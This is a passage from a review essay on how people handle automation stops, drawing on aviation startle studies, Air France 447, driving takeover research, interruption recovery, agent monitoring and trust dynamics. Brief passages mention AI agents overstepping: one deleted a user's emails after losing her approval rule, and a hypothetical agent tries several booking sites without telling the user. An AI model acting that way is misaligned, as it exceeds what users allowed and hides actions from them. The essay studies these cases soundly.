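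In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short flights in a moving simulator. The events included a lightning strike, an engine failure and a main display that went black. During each event the pilots heard a series of numbers and had to click a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Afterwards they rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

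Pilots took 49 milliseconds longer to answer for each additional point of startle, after the researchers accounted for surprise and for differences between pilots and flights. The difference between the lowest and highest ratings was about a fifth of a second. Handling a failed engine slowed answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, so the work of flying a damaged aircraft could matter more than startle. More experienced pilots slowed down less.

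Surprise had no significant effect once the researchers had made the same allowances. They had expected surprised pilots to use up mental capacity making sense of an odd event, and suggest that their events may have been too easy to explain. A pilot whose main display goes black knows roughly what has happened and can look at the backup. The pilots had also heard definitions of startle and surprise before they flew, so they presumably expected something unusual. They rated themselves afterwards, so some may have concluded that an event had startled them because they had coped badly with it.

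### What the body does when a machine stops

Chen and colleagues cite evidence that unexpected events in flight can raise pilots' heart rates, widen their pupils and worsen their performance, though this doesn't show that the arousal causes the worse performance. Findings about startle are mixed. Some studies found a brief loss of mental efficiency, while others found little effect, or even better performance on demanding tasks.

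For *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal*, Stephenson, Eimontaite and colleagues (2020) took 37 people, with an average age of 68, on rides around a university campus in a four-seat pod that travelled at walking speed. Participants believed the pod was driving itself, but a hidden operator was steering it by remote control. On one journey, it stopped at a destination the passenger had chosen. On another, an assistant answered his phone and walked in front of the pod, which braked suddenly. A screen then displayed a message that the vehicle had detected a hazard and would continue shortly.

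Thirty participants provided usable data from a wristband. Their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in the 30 seconds after the unexpected stop than in the 30 seconds before it. It did not rise after the planned stop. Heart rate rose slightly around the unexpected stop, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trust was as high after the journey with the unexpected stop as after the one with the planned stop.

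The arousal may have been a reaction to the person who had just stepped in front of the vehicle, rather than to the stop itself. A passenger in an ordinary taxi might have reacted the same way. The pod also braked with a different force in the unexpected stop than in the planned one. The researchers would have needed an unannounced stop on an empty path to isolate the effect of surprise.

After the unexpected stop, 47 per cent of passengers' glances went to the road ahead and 30 per cent to the screen, compared with 21 and 53 per cent at the planned stop. Stephenson and colleagues interpret this as attention narrowing onto the hazard. But at the planned stop passengers had to press a button on the screen to continue, which gave them a reason to look at it.

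These people had nothing to take over. They felt mild arousal, and they received an immediate explanation and an assurance that the journey would resume. An operator who has to act without knowing why the machine stopped is in a harder position.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, used the recovered flight data and cockpit voice recordings to set out what happened next in its 2012 final report.

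Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and then the system that controls engine thrust did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One co-pilot took over and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

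To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it, and the one at the controls mostly kept pulling back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, and everyone on board died.

The warning was also confusing. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle as invalid and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The recordings establish this sequence but not how he interpreted it.

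The BEA concluded that startle "played a major role" in destabilising the flight path and in the crew's failure to understand the situation. This is an informed judgement, because flight recorders don't measure fear and the investigators inferred the crew's state of mind from control movements, speech and what the crew failed to do. They also criticised training for repeating well-known exercises and giving crews little practice at reacting to the unexpected.

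Startle can explain an abrupt pull on the controls better than it can explain the minutes that followed. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, the lightning strike affected pilots' answers only briefly. The crew of flight 447 still had a stalled aircraft, an intermittent warning, and no explanation that fitted both. In Landman and colleagues' model, this would be a failure to find a new frame under stress. That seems to explain better than startle why they never recovered. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, so the disconnection alone did not make the accident inevitable.

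### A flaw in one operator, or a breakdown between people and machines

After such an accident, one can ask what the pilots should have known or noticed, or why a trained crew and a largely working aircraft failed together. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes these as two fundamentally different approaches to automation surprise. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) compares a leading model of each.

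Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model focuses on the individual. In this model, a person who trusts the automation too much checks it less and less while nothing goes wrong, and so loses track of what it is doing. The model assumes there is an ideal way to allocate attention against which the operator can be judged. The remedy is to make people less prone to complacency, chiefly through training. De Boer and Dekker infer that alarms or a second crew member should also help.

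In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's 2016 model of sense-making, pilots continually fit what they observe to their current understanding, and are surprised when it no longer fits. Gaps in knowledge still contribute, but so do confusing modes, poor displays and conflicting goals. The model supports training pilots with ambiguous and conflicting information. Woods and Sarter, who also treat surprise as a breakdown in coordination, would simplify the modes and display what the automation is about to do.

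De Boer and Dekker tested the models on the Dutch survey, in which 180 pilots described their most recent surprise. They argue that if the individual model were right, a surprise would considerably reduce trust, an alarm or colleague would often reveal the problem, and pilots would blame too much trust or poor awareness. But 59 per cent of pilots reported no change in trust, and 89 per cent of those who answered said they had discovered the problem themselves. The cause they named most often was a system malfunction, in 63 per cent of events. De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sense-making model fits better.

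The test is weaker than this suggests. De Boer and Dekker interpret a pilot's answer of "malfunction" as a sign that the pilot misunderstood a working system, because aircraft systems are very reliable. But some of these pilots were probably right, since Trippe and Mauro attributed about a quarter of their cases to the autoflight system or other equipment. The survey also asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours events they noticed themselves. Air traffic control discovered none of the surprises in the survey, but it noticed a fifth of those in Trippe and Mauro's reports before the pilots did or at the same time.

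De Boer and Dekker's percentages also have different bases. They report that pilots cited too much trust in 38 cases, or 12 per cent, and a lack of system knowledge in 19 per cent. But 38 is 12 per cent of all 315 reasons given and 21 per cent of the 180 events, while the 63 per cent for malfunctions can only be a share of events. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge, and this part of the evidence hardly favours either model.

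It is also debatable whether a lack of knowledge counts against an explanation based on the individual. The two 737 MAX accidents show that it matters why the knowledge was missing. Lion Air's pilots did not know about MCAS, but only because nobody had told them. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it, but this was evidently not enough to prevent their crash in March 2019.

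Dekker describes another accident in which there was no appropriate training, guidance or documentation, and pilots were unlikely to have met the problem before, so nobody could reasonably have expected the crew to know better. Mauro and colleagues' results suggest a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, since pilots still had gaps in their understanding after thousands of hours of flying. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, which data it uses, what target it pursues and what it does when it reaches the target or fails to. This would train individuals to deal with complexity they did not create. The sense-making account seems right about where many surprises come from, though better knowledge would still prevent some of them.

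### How far this applies to AI agents

These studies are about pilots and passengers, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. But Woods and Sarter's conditions seem to hold for many agents. An agent acts without an immediately preceding instruction almost by definition, since one request can set off many actions.

Feedback can also be weak, as when Operator froze silently on first-time users in 2025. The log in Manus moved too fast to read, so its data was available but hard to use. The users who misunderstood Operator's requests to sign in also had gaps in their mental models.

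Summer Yue's trouble with OpenClaw resembles an indirect mode change. If her explanation is right, the software lost her approval rule without a command from her, and she found out from what the agent did to her inbox, much as a crew discovers a mode change when the aircraft misses its target altitude.

Ordinary mode errors seem likely too. A programmer might turn on auto-approval for a harmless task, forget about it, and give the agent a riskier task the next day, believing it will ask before deleting anything. An agent could also compensate for problems without telling the user. Suppose the traveller's agent gets an error on a hotel's payment page, tries two other booking sites and then stops. She may see only the last error and not know that the first two attempts could have created bookings.

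Some of the remedies may not work for agents based on language models. A pilot can learn that an autopilot doesn't respond to a new altitude once it has begun capturing the old one, because the rule is fixed. A language model may respond differently to the same request on different days, so a user has fewer fixed rules to learn. The user can ask the agent why it stopped, which a pilot can't do with an autopilot, but the answer may be wrong.

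Startle probably matters less with agents than in a cockpit. An agent usually halts without a noise or a jolt, and often nothing gets worse while the user works out what happened. Yue's case was closer to an emergency, because the agent was still deleting her emails as she ran to her computer.

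## Regaining control and attention after a stop

Someone who has recovered from the surprise of a stop may still be poorly prepared to continue the task. They need to know what the system was doing, and they may need skills they haven't used for months. People who have been least involved in the work tend to be short of both this knowledge and these skills.

### Losing skill and awareness

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring an automated industrial plant may control it like a beginner when he has to take over. Experienced operators make few adjustments when they change a setting by hand, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing above and below the target. If the readings start to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether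 the plant is faulty or his own corrections are to blame. He is also likely to be taking over because something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people find it easier to recall what they use often. Many of the operators who monitored automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack that experience.

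Even a well-practiced operator needs to know the current state of the plant. According to Bainbridge, operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over immediately has much less information to act on.

Telling people to watch more closely doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

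Bainbridge argues for these claims but does not test them in an experiment. The paper cites studies that compared experienced and inexperienced operators, but none that followed the same operators as their skills declined.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the role of awareness in the difficulty people have taking over from automation when it fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and studied what happened when it failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, which means a poor grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

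Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is a shift from active to passive processing. For example, someone watching a program choose a route doesn't have to work through the options. If that is right, people can lose track of a task without losing any skill. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes one remedy, which is to use intermediate levels of automation that leave part of the task to the person.

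The same may be true of AI agents, though this is an inference. If an agent writes a whole program and then halts at a failing test, the programmer has to read the code before she can repair it, whereas if she had written half of it herself, she would already understand that half. In Guo and colleagues' study of web agents, the collaborative users often took steps of their own. They might have coped better with a sudden halt than the hands-off users, but the researchers did not test this.

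### From the warning to the first action

Suppose a driver is playing a puzzle game on her phone when her car warns that it is about to stop driving itself. She has to notice the warning, look at the road, put down the phone, and move her hands and feet to the controls. She also has to understand the traffic and choose what to do before she steers or brakes, and then settle back into driving. These stages can overlap, so she may be holding the wheel before she understands why she has to take over.

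*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, compiles 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, about five times as many studies as the largest earlier review. The averages vary widely. Drivers took 0.87 seconds in one experiment where they had to brake for a prominent red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in another where they saw a 60-second countdown.

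The earlier review, by Eriksson and Stanton, covered 25 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.96 seconds. Drivers took longer when they had more notice, averaging 1.14 seconds with 3 seconds' notice and 3.04 seconds with 7. Takeover time therefore partly measures how quickly drivers choose to act, rather than how quickly they can. Zhang and colleagues say future research should separate the two.

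Zhang and colleagues studied what affects takeover time by comparing conditions within the same study, looking for correlations across studies, and combining both approaches in one statistical model. With all three methods, they found that drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, when they could hear or feel the warning, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers were slower when holding a device or doing something else that required looking away. Age had no consistent effect.

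Earlier takeovers affect how drivers handle later ones, and a driver's first real takeover may come after months without one. Studies that average over several takeovers in an hour may overestimate how well drivers respond on the road. Almost all the studies also used simulators, where a slow response cannot injure anyone.

Conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread, so whatever slows a typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. They add that the meta-analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

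### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

A driver can brake within a second of a warning without checking whether a lorry is close behind her. Her takeover time would be excellent, but steering might have been safer. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same problem, because people who must act at once have no time to check and think first.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes several studies in which faster reactions did not always mean better driving. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. In another, some warning displays led to faster reactions but poorer driving. In a third, some drivers pressed the brake pedal, which counted as taking over, but did nothing else to prevent a collision.

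These comparisons don't show that hurrying is always harmful. A driver with three seconds' notice has less room for any manoeuvre than one with seven, so she might drive worse even if she understood the traffic equally well. For a given amount of notice, acting sooner also leaves more time to correct a mistake.

### How long driving takes to settle

Gruden and colleagues also measured what happens after drivers take over. They combined two experiments in a moving simulator, with 30 and 28 drivers and 704 takeovers in all. On each 16-minute trip through a city, participants played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove itself. Four times per trip, the car sounded a tone and gave them five seconds to take over, for example to drive past a school or park. (Before some takeovers, a visual countdown began five seconds earlier.)

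The researchers divided the period after each takeover into short windows, the last starting at 12 seconds. They considered a measure stable from the first window in which it did not differ significantly from any later window.

| Measure | When it became stable |
| --- | --- |
| Share of time looking away from the road | About 2 seconds after takeover |
| Pupil size, a sign of mental effort | About 6 seconds |
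| Steering | About 8 seconds |
| Speed | 8 to 10 seconds |
| Heart rate | More than 10 seconds |
| Skin conductance | Not by the end of the measurements |

The 2.96-second average from the earlier review plus the time that steering and speed took to settle comes to roughly 11 to 13 seconds. Gruden and colleagues argue that a car should give about that much notice, but researchers typically give about six seconds. The drivers also remained aroused after their driving had settled, and Gruden and colleagues suspect they would have reacted worse to a second emergency.

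The times depend on the definition of stability. A measure that was still changing slowly at 10 seconds could count as stable, because there was only one later window to compare it with. The road also affects the result, since a driver who has taken over to park has to slow down and turn the wheel however well she has settled. Comparing these drivers with people who drove the same stretch by hand throughout would separate the effects of the takeover from those of the road.

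Other methods give longer times. Gruden and colleagues cite three experiments in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another study, more than five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers still spent over 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane.

### Warnings that indicate what to do

A warning can save time by indicating what kind of action the driver needs to take. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a warning still helps when something, such as a ringing phone, distracts the driver just after it.

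The analysis covered 45 people with an average age of 23, who watched videos of a car driving along an empty four-lane road. In each trial, a symbol appeared for three-quarters of a second. It signalled a lane change, a speed change, or only that one of the two was coming. A road sign then gave the new lane or speed, and the participant pressed a left or right button. In half the trials, they first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real German word.

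People responded in 585 milliseconds on average after an informative symbol and 628 after an uninformative one. Informative symbols sped up responses by 50 milliseconds when the road sign followed directly and by 37 when the word task came in between. Neither the type of symbol nor the word task significantly affected the error rate, which averaged below 1 per cent.

The interruption did not make informative warnings worse than uninformative ones. Berger and colleagues had thought it might, because earlier research suggested that people suppress a task they have prepared for when they have to switch to another. They still conclude that interruptions are harmful and recommend muting phone calls during a takeover, but responses after the word task were no slower overall, at 604 milliseconds compared with 610. These times start when the road sign appears, so they leave out the second or so that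 participants spent on the word task and the blank pause after it. In a car, that second would matter much more than the 13 milliseconds by which the benefit of informative warnings shrank.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels only 1.2 metres in the 43 milliseconds that an informative symbol saved. The saving might be larger in real traffic, because these participants were already looking at the screen and had only two buttons to choose between. Unlike ordinary drivers, they also practised beforehand and received a warning in every trial.

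### When an agent's question interrupts other work

People who use an AI agent in an office face a similar problem when the agent halts while they are doing something else. They have to remember what the agent was doing, deal with the halt, and then return to their own work. The time it takes to resume a task after an interruption is called the resumption lag.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain why resuming takes time. Earlier theories had treated a suspended goal as something the mind stores in a special place and can retrieve whenever it needs to. Altmann and Trafton argue that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and compete with one another. The goal with the highest activation at a given moment directs what a person does. Activation depends on how often and how recently the goal was in use:

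m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation of the goal, n is the number of times the person has retrieved it from memory, and T is the time in seconds since they formed it.

Suppose a writer decides to move an example to her introduction and concentrates on that goal for two seconds. The model allows about ten retrievals per second, so n is 20 and the goal's activation, m, is ln(20/√2), or 2.65. Then an agent asks her a question. If she doesn't think about the example for a minute, m falls to 0.93, and after ten minutes it is −0.20. These values matter only in comparison with those of other goals. If she has just spent two seconds concentrating on how to answer the agent, that goal has an activation of 2.65, well above that of the older goal.

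In this model, a person needs a cue to return to her older goal. A half-typed sentence might remind her of what she was about to do, but only if she had the sentence and the goal in mind together before she turned away. An interruption that demands immediate attention gives her no time to link them. She has a better chance of remembering the goal if she can first finish her sentence or make a note.

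How much someone has to remember also depends on when she is interrupted. Altmann and Trafton use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, a player planning the first move has to remember where each of the three larger disks must go. An interruption at that point could make her forget the plan. After eight moves, the largest disk is in place and none of those goals is still pending, so an interruption would not have that effect. Someone who has just finished a section of a report is in a similar position.

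Altmann and Trafton tested the model on existing records of people solving this puzzle, in which players suspend goals as part of the solution, not because of an outside interruption. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people during a related puzzle, the Tower of London. People took longer to retrieve their goal after a longer interruption, as the model predicts, and also after a more complex one. People should therefore take longer to return to their task after an agent asks a question that requires some thought than after it asks for a simple yes or no, even excluding the time spent answering.

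### Waits of about a minute

Agents often work for a minute or two at a time, which is too long to watch comfortably but hardly long enough to start anything else. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But most found the agent's record of its reasoning hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

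These people could not plan their waits because they did not know how long an agent would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The same person often missed the end of a run despite watching for it, as research on vigilance would predict.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own window. It lists decisions the agent has made without instructions and suggests ideas to explore. The user can also ask it questions without disturbing the agent. Sixteen people used an agent for two tasks of about 15 minutes each, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made video clips and the other half built small web applications. All participants could do whatever they normally did while waiting.

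The researchers logged 119 waits. The median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it. Participants spent 35 per cent of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar, and 13 per cent with it. These figures leave out phones and other programs, so they understate how much of the time people's attention was elsewhere.

Participants also felt their attention was less fragmented with Sidecar. The median rating for fragmentation fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale, but the rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Six people noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. But many said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code, so they depended on it to pick out the right decisions. Five mentioned its novelty as a reason for using it, and a single hour-long session can't show whether they would keep reading its suggestions.

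Pu and colleagues argue that resumption lag does not capture the whole burden of leaving an agent. A person who leaves an ordinary task can forget about it until they return, but an agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, so its user has to keep checking. Six participants described being pulled away from a side task to attend to the agent. One said, "You're constantly checking, your vigilance is everywhere."

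### The cost of checking on an agent

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this checking in a more controlled task. Thirty people did arithmetic while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to make two mistakes in every column of 16 scores. Participants gained one point for each correct sum and three for each correct score in the spreadsheet, but lost 12 for each wrong score.

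Each participant completed eight sessions of eight minutes. In two sessions they did both tasks themselves, and in the other six they used the agent with one of three displays. The first was an ordinary chat window, and the second added a small window with a text summary of what the agent was doing. The third, Sidekick, added a screenshot and a colour that changed if the agent seemed to be in trouble. When the user came back, it also replayed the agent's recent actions while the agent was paused.

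| | Alone | Chat | Chat and text summary | Sidekick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Errors in the spreadsheet | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds of monitoring per switch | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Using an agent was usually better than working alone, but checking on it took a lot of time. Multiplying the last two rows suggests that participants spent about 170 seconds of each eight-minute session monitoring the agent with the chat window and about 108 with Sidekick. The differences between displays in switching and monitoring time were not statistically significant, so Sidekick may not have saved time.

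People left 1.2 fewer errors in the spreadsheet with Sidekick than with the chat window. Correcting a wrong score was worth 15 points (a gain of 3 instead of a loss of 12), so this difference accounts for 18 of Sidekick's 20-point lead in this part of the task. The lead would probably have been smaller with a milder penalty. Arithmetic scores did not differ significantly between displays, and Sidekick's lead over the chat window in total score was not statistically significant.

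Many participants said the colours helped, but they may not have helped with the planted mistakes. The display turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, and two wrong scores in a column might not have changed it. Because Sidekick combined several features, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The text summary seems to have falsely reassured some people. One said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

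### How a 20-second question can take two minutes

Suppose the traveller is writing her conference talk while an agent looks for a hotel. The agent stops to ask whether a hotel three kilometres from the venue would do. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Her time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | The agent stops and asks its question, but she is in another window and doesn't notice | – |
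| 10:01:30 | She sees the question and scrolls back to find out which hotels the agent has already rejected | 40 seconds |
| 10:02:10 | She thinks about the distance and answers | 20 seconds |
| 10:02:30 | She watches to make sure that the agent has started again | 10 seconds |
| 10:02:40 | She returns to her talk and rereads the last paragraph to find her place, which takes until 10:03:30 | 50 seconds |

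The question takes two minutes of her time, six times as long as she spends answering it, and leaves the agent idle for two and a half minutes. Only the 10 seconds of watching has any basis in measurement, since Chang and colleagues' participants spent about 9 to 13 seconds on the agent each time they switched to it. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues measured how long people took to find their place in their own work afterwards.

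She loses the most time picking up the agent's task and then returning to her own. If she had been watching the agent when it stopped, she could have avoided both delays, but she would not have written any of her talk. Checking on the agent twice before it asked anything, at 10 seconds each time, would have added 20 seconds.

### What can wait and what cannot

The comparison between drivers and agent users doesn't hold for time pressure, because a driver may have only seconds to act, while the user of a coding agent can often leave it halted until they are ready to return. Takeover time, though useful for studying cars, is therefore a poor measure for most agents, where it matters more whether the user understands what the agent has done.

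Bainbridge makes a similar distinction between industrial processes. She recommends automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap. An operator can shut down a process by hand if it can be left for several minutes while he works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised because nobody can switch it off. A car falls between these cases. Gruden and colleagues cite two studies that found stabilisation almost impossible in some situations and recommended that the car stop automatically, without asking the driver to take over.

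Some agents' tasks are also hard to leave half done. Suppose an agent stops halfway through moving a shop's customer records to a new database. If the shop keeps taking orders, some may go to the old database and some to the new one, and the records get more mixed up the longer the agent waits. The user's situation is then closer to the driver's, although she probably has minutes instead of seconds to act.

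When a task can wait, people may forget its details before they resume it. The driver has just seen the road, but someone who returns to a halted agent the next morning may not remember why she rejected its first plan. In Altmann and Trafton's model, her goals lose activation overnight.

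## How a stop changes trust

Once the traveller has sorted out her hotel, she has to decide whether to let the agent book her next trip. How the stop affects her trust depends on what she thinks caused it. Suppose the agent halted at the hotel's payment page and displayed no reason. She couldn't tell from the screen whether it had crashed or was waiting for her because its dates didn't match the conference. She should trust it less with payments if it had crashed, but probably more if it was waiting for her.

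Whether she would be wrong to lose trust in the agent depends on how capable it is. One way to judge that is to compare how often it gets dates wrong with how often she does.

### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. They could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual, and rated their trust after every trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after a pump failed on trials 26 and 40.

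Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that people tend to use automation when their trust in it is higher than their confidence in themselves, and to switch to manual control when their self-confidence is higher. Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust from 8 to 6 out of 10. An expert who rates her own skill at 7 would switch to manual control, while a beginner who rates his at 4 would leave the automation on.

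A stop may also change what people do by changing their confidence in themselves. Someone who takes over and does badly may go back to the machine even if she trusts it no more than before. Bainbridge described operators whose skills fade after years of monitoring. These operators may have to rely on automation they no longer trust.

In a survey of 628 drivers who use automated steering and speed control, 76 per cent said they switch it off when they don't trust it, and 68 per cent said they do so when driving is fun (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023, *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust*).

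### How much one success or failure matters

Yang and colleagues measured how trust changes from one event to the next. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and later asked them, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants chose a picture, saw a suggestion from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

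| First choice | Aid's suggestion | Final choice | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In comparisons between rows that differ only in the aid's suggestion, a failure lowered trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as a success raised it. An unbiased person would show a similar asymmetry, though researchers often call it a negativity bias. Suppose she has seen an aid succeed 8 times out of 10 and estimates its reliability at 80 per cent. Another success would raise her estimate to 9 out of 11, or 82 per cent, and a failure would lower it to 8 out of 11, or 73 per cent. Because she expected a success, a failure would lower her estimate four times as much as a success would raise it.

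For someone like this with trust T, on a scale from 0 to 1, losses of trust are T/(1 − T) times as large as gains. Yang and colleagues' three groups ended with average trust of 57, 74 and 82 out of 100, so the formula gives ratios of about 1.3, 2.8 and 4.4. The measured ratios fall within that range, so they are not good evidence that people overreact to failures. This reasoning assumes that participants used the trust scale to estimate reliability, which they may not have done.

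An error by the aid also lowered trust more when the person ended up with the wrong answer (5.0 points, against 3.7 when they ended up with the right one). Yang and colleagues treat this as a bias, because the aid was equally wrong in both cases. But the people who ended up wrong had given up a correct answer on the aid's advice, so they had some reason to resent it more. If the finding carries over to agents, a traveller who notices before paying that the agent chose the wrong month may be too forgiving, since the agent is just as likely to repeat the mistake.

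### A simple rule for loss and recovery

A short formula can illustrate how unequal losses and gains add up. Let T be trust, from 0 to 1, and let o be 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. After each event, T becomes:

T + a(o − T)

Here trust moves a fraction a of the way to o. Suppose a is 0.3 after a failure and 0.1 after a success. Someone whose trust is 0.8 drops to 0.8 + 0.3(0 − 0.8) = 0.56 after one failure. The next success raises it to 0.56 + 0.1(1 − 0.56) = 0.604, and each further success adds a little less. Trust reaches 0.79 after seven successes and 0.81 after eight, so it takes eight successes to make up for one failure.

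These rates are only an illustration. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) uses the same two rates in a theoretical model, but *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) supports the three-to-one ratio with evidence from marriages, repeated games and product failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts the ratio at 1.5. If a were 0.15 after a failure, five successes would be enough.

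Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a different model to ratings from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. In this model, a person keeps a running total of good experiences, α, and another of bad ones, β. Trust is the good share of the total:

T = α / (α + β)

In Guo and Yang's model, each success adds one fixed amount to α, and each failure adds another to β. They estimated both amounts for each person, and for most people the amount for a failure was larger. This is better evidence of overreaction than the raw losses and gains in trust, because the model already accounts for a failure being more surprising when trust is high. The model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07.

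Suppose a success adds 20 to α and a failure adds 50 to β, as in an example by Guo and Yang. Someone with α = 80 and β = 20 has trust of α/(α + β) = 0.8. A failure lowers it to 80/150, or 0.53, and she needs ten successes to get back to 0.8. With ten times as much experience (α = 800 and β = 200), a failure would lower her trust only to 0.76, but she would still need ten successes to recover.

The two models therefore disagree about how much trust people lose when a system that has worked well for a long time first fails. In Guo and Yang's model the loss is small, while in the simple rule any failure removes 30 per cent of a person's trust. A single formula probably won't suit everyone, since Guo and Yang found three types of people, whom they call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

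### Drivers whose car swerved

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tracked trust during and after a failure. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving made three simulated motorway trips of about 15 minutes each. The car drove itself, and they could watch YouTube on a tablet or take over whenever they wanted. Eight times per trip, a voice asked them to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7.

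The first trip was sunny and uneventful. On the second, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well the drive went. (Everyone received full payment in the end.)

| | Low-risk trip | High-risk trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
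| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Drivers changed their behavior as well as what they said, which Ebinger and colleagues consider an appropriate response to risk. The high-risk trip combined bad weather, money and a car that drove worse, so the drop in trust may have been partly a reaction to poor steering. Everyone also made the low-risk trip first, but Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have made the drop smaller, because trust usually grows with use.

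On the third trip, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the trip for half the drivers and late for the other half. In the early group, trust fell after the first swerve. It was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, and it fully recovered over the next two ratings.

Drivers quickly began looking at the road more after the failure and went back to the video about as quickly, whereas their trust changed gradually. Asking them about their trust would have suggested that they were still wary when they had already gone back to the video. The difference between monitoring and trust may be partly due to measurement, because the researchers averaged monitoring over whole minutes.

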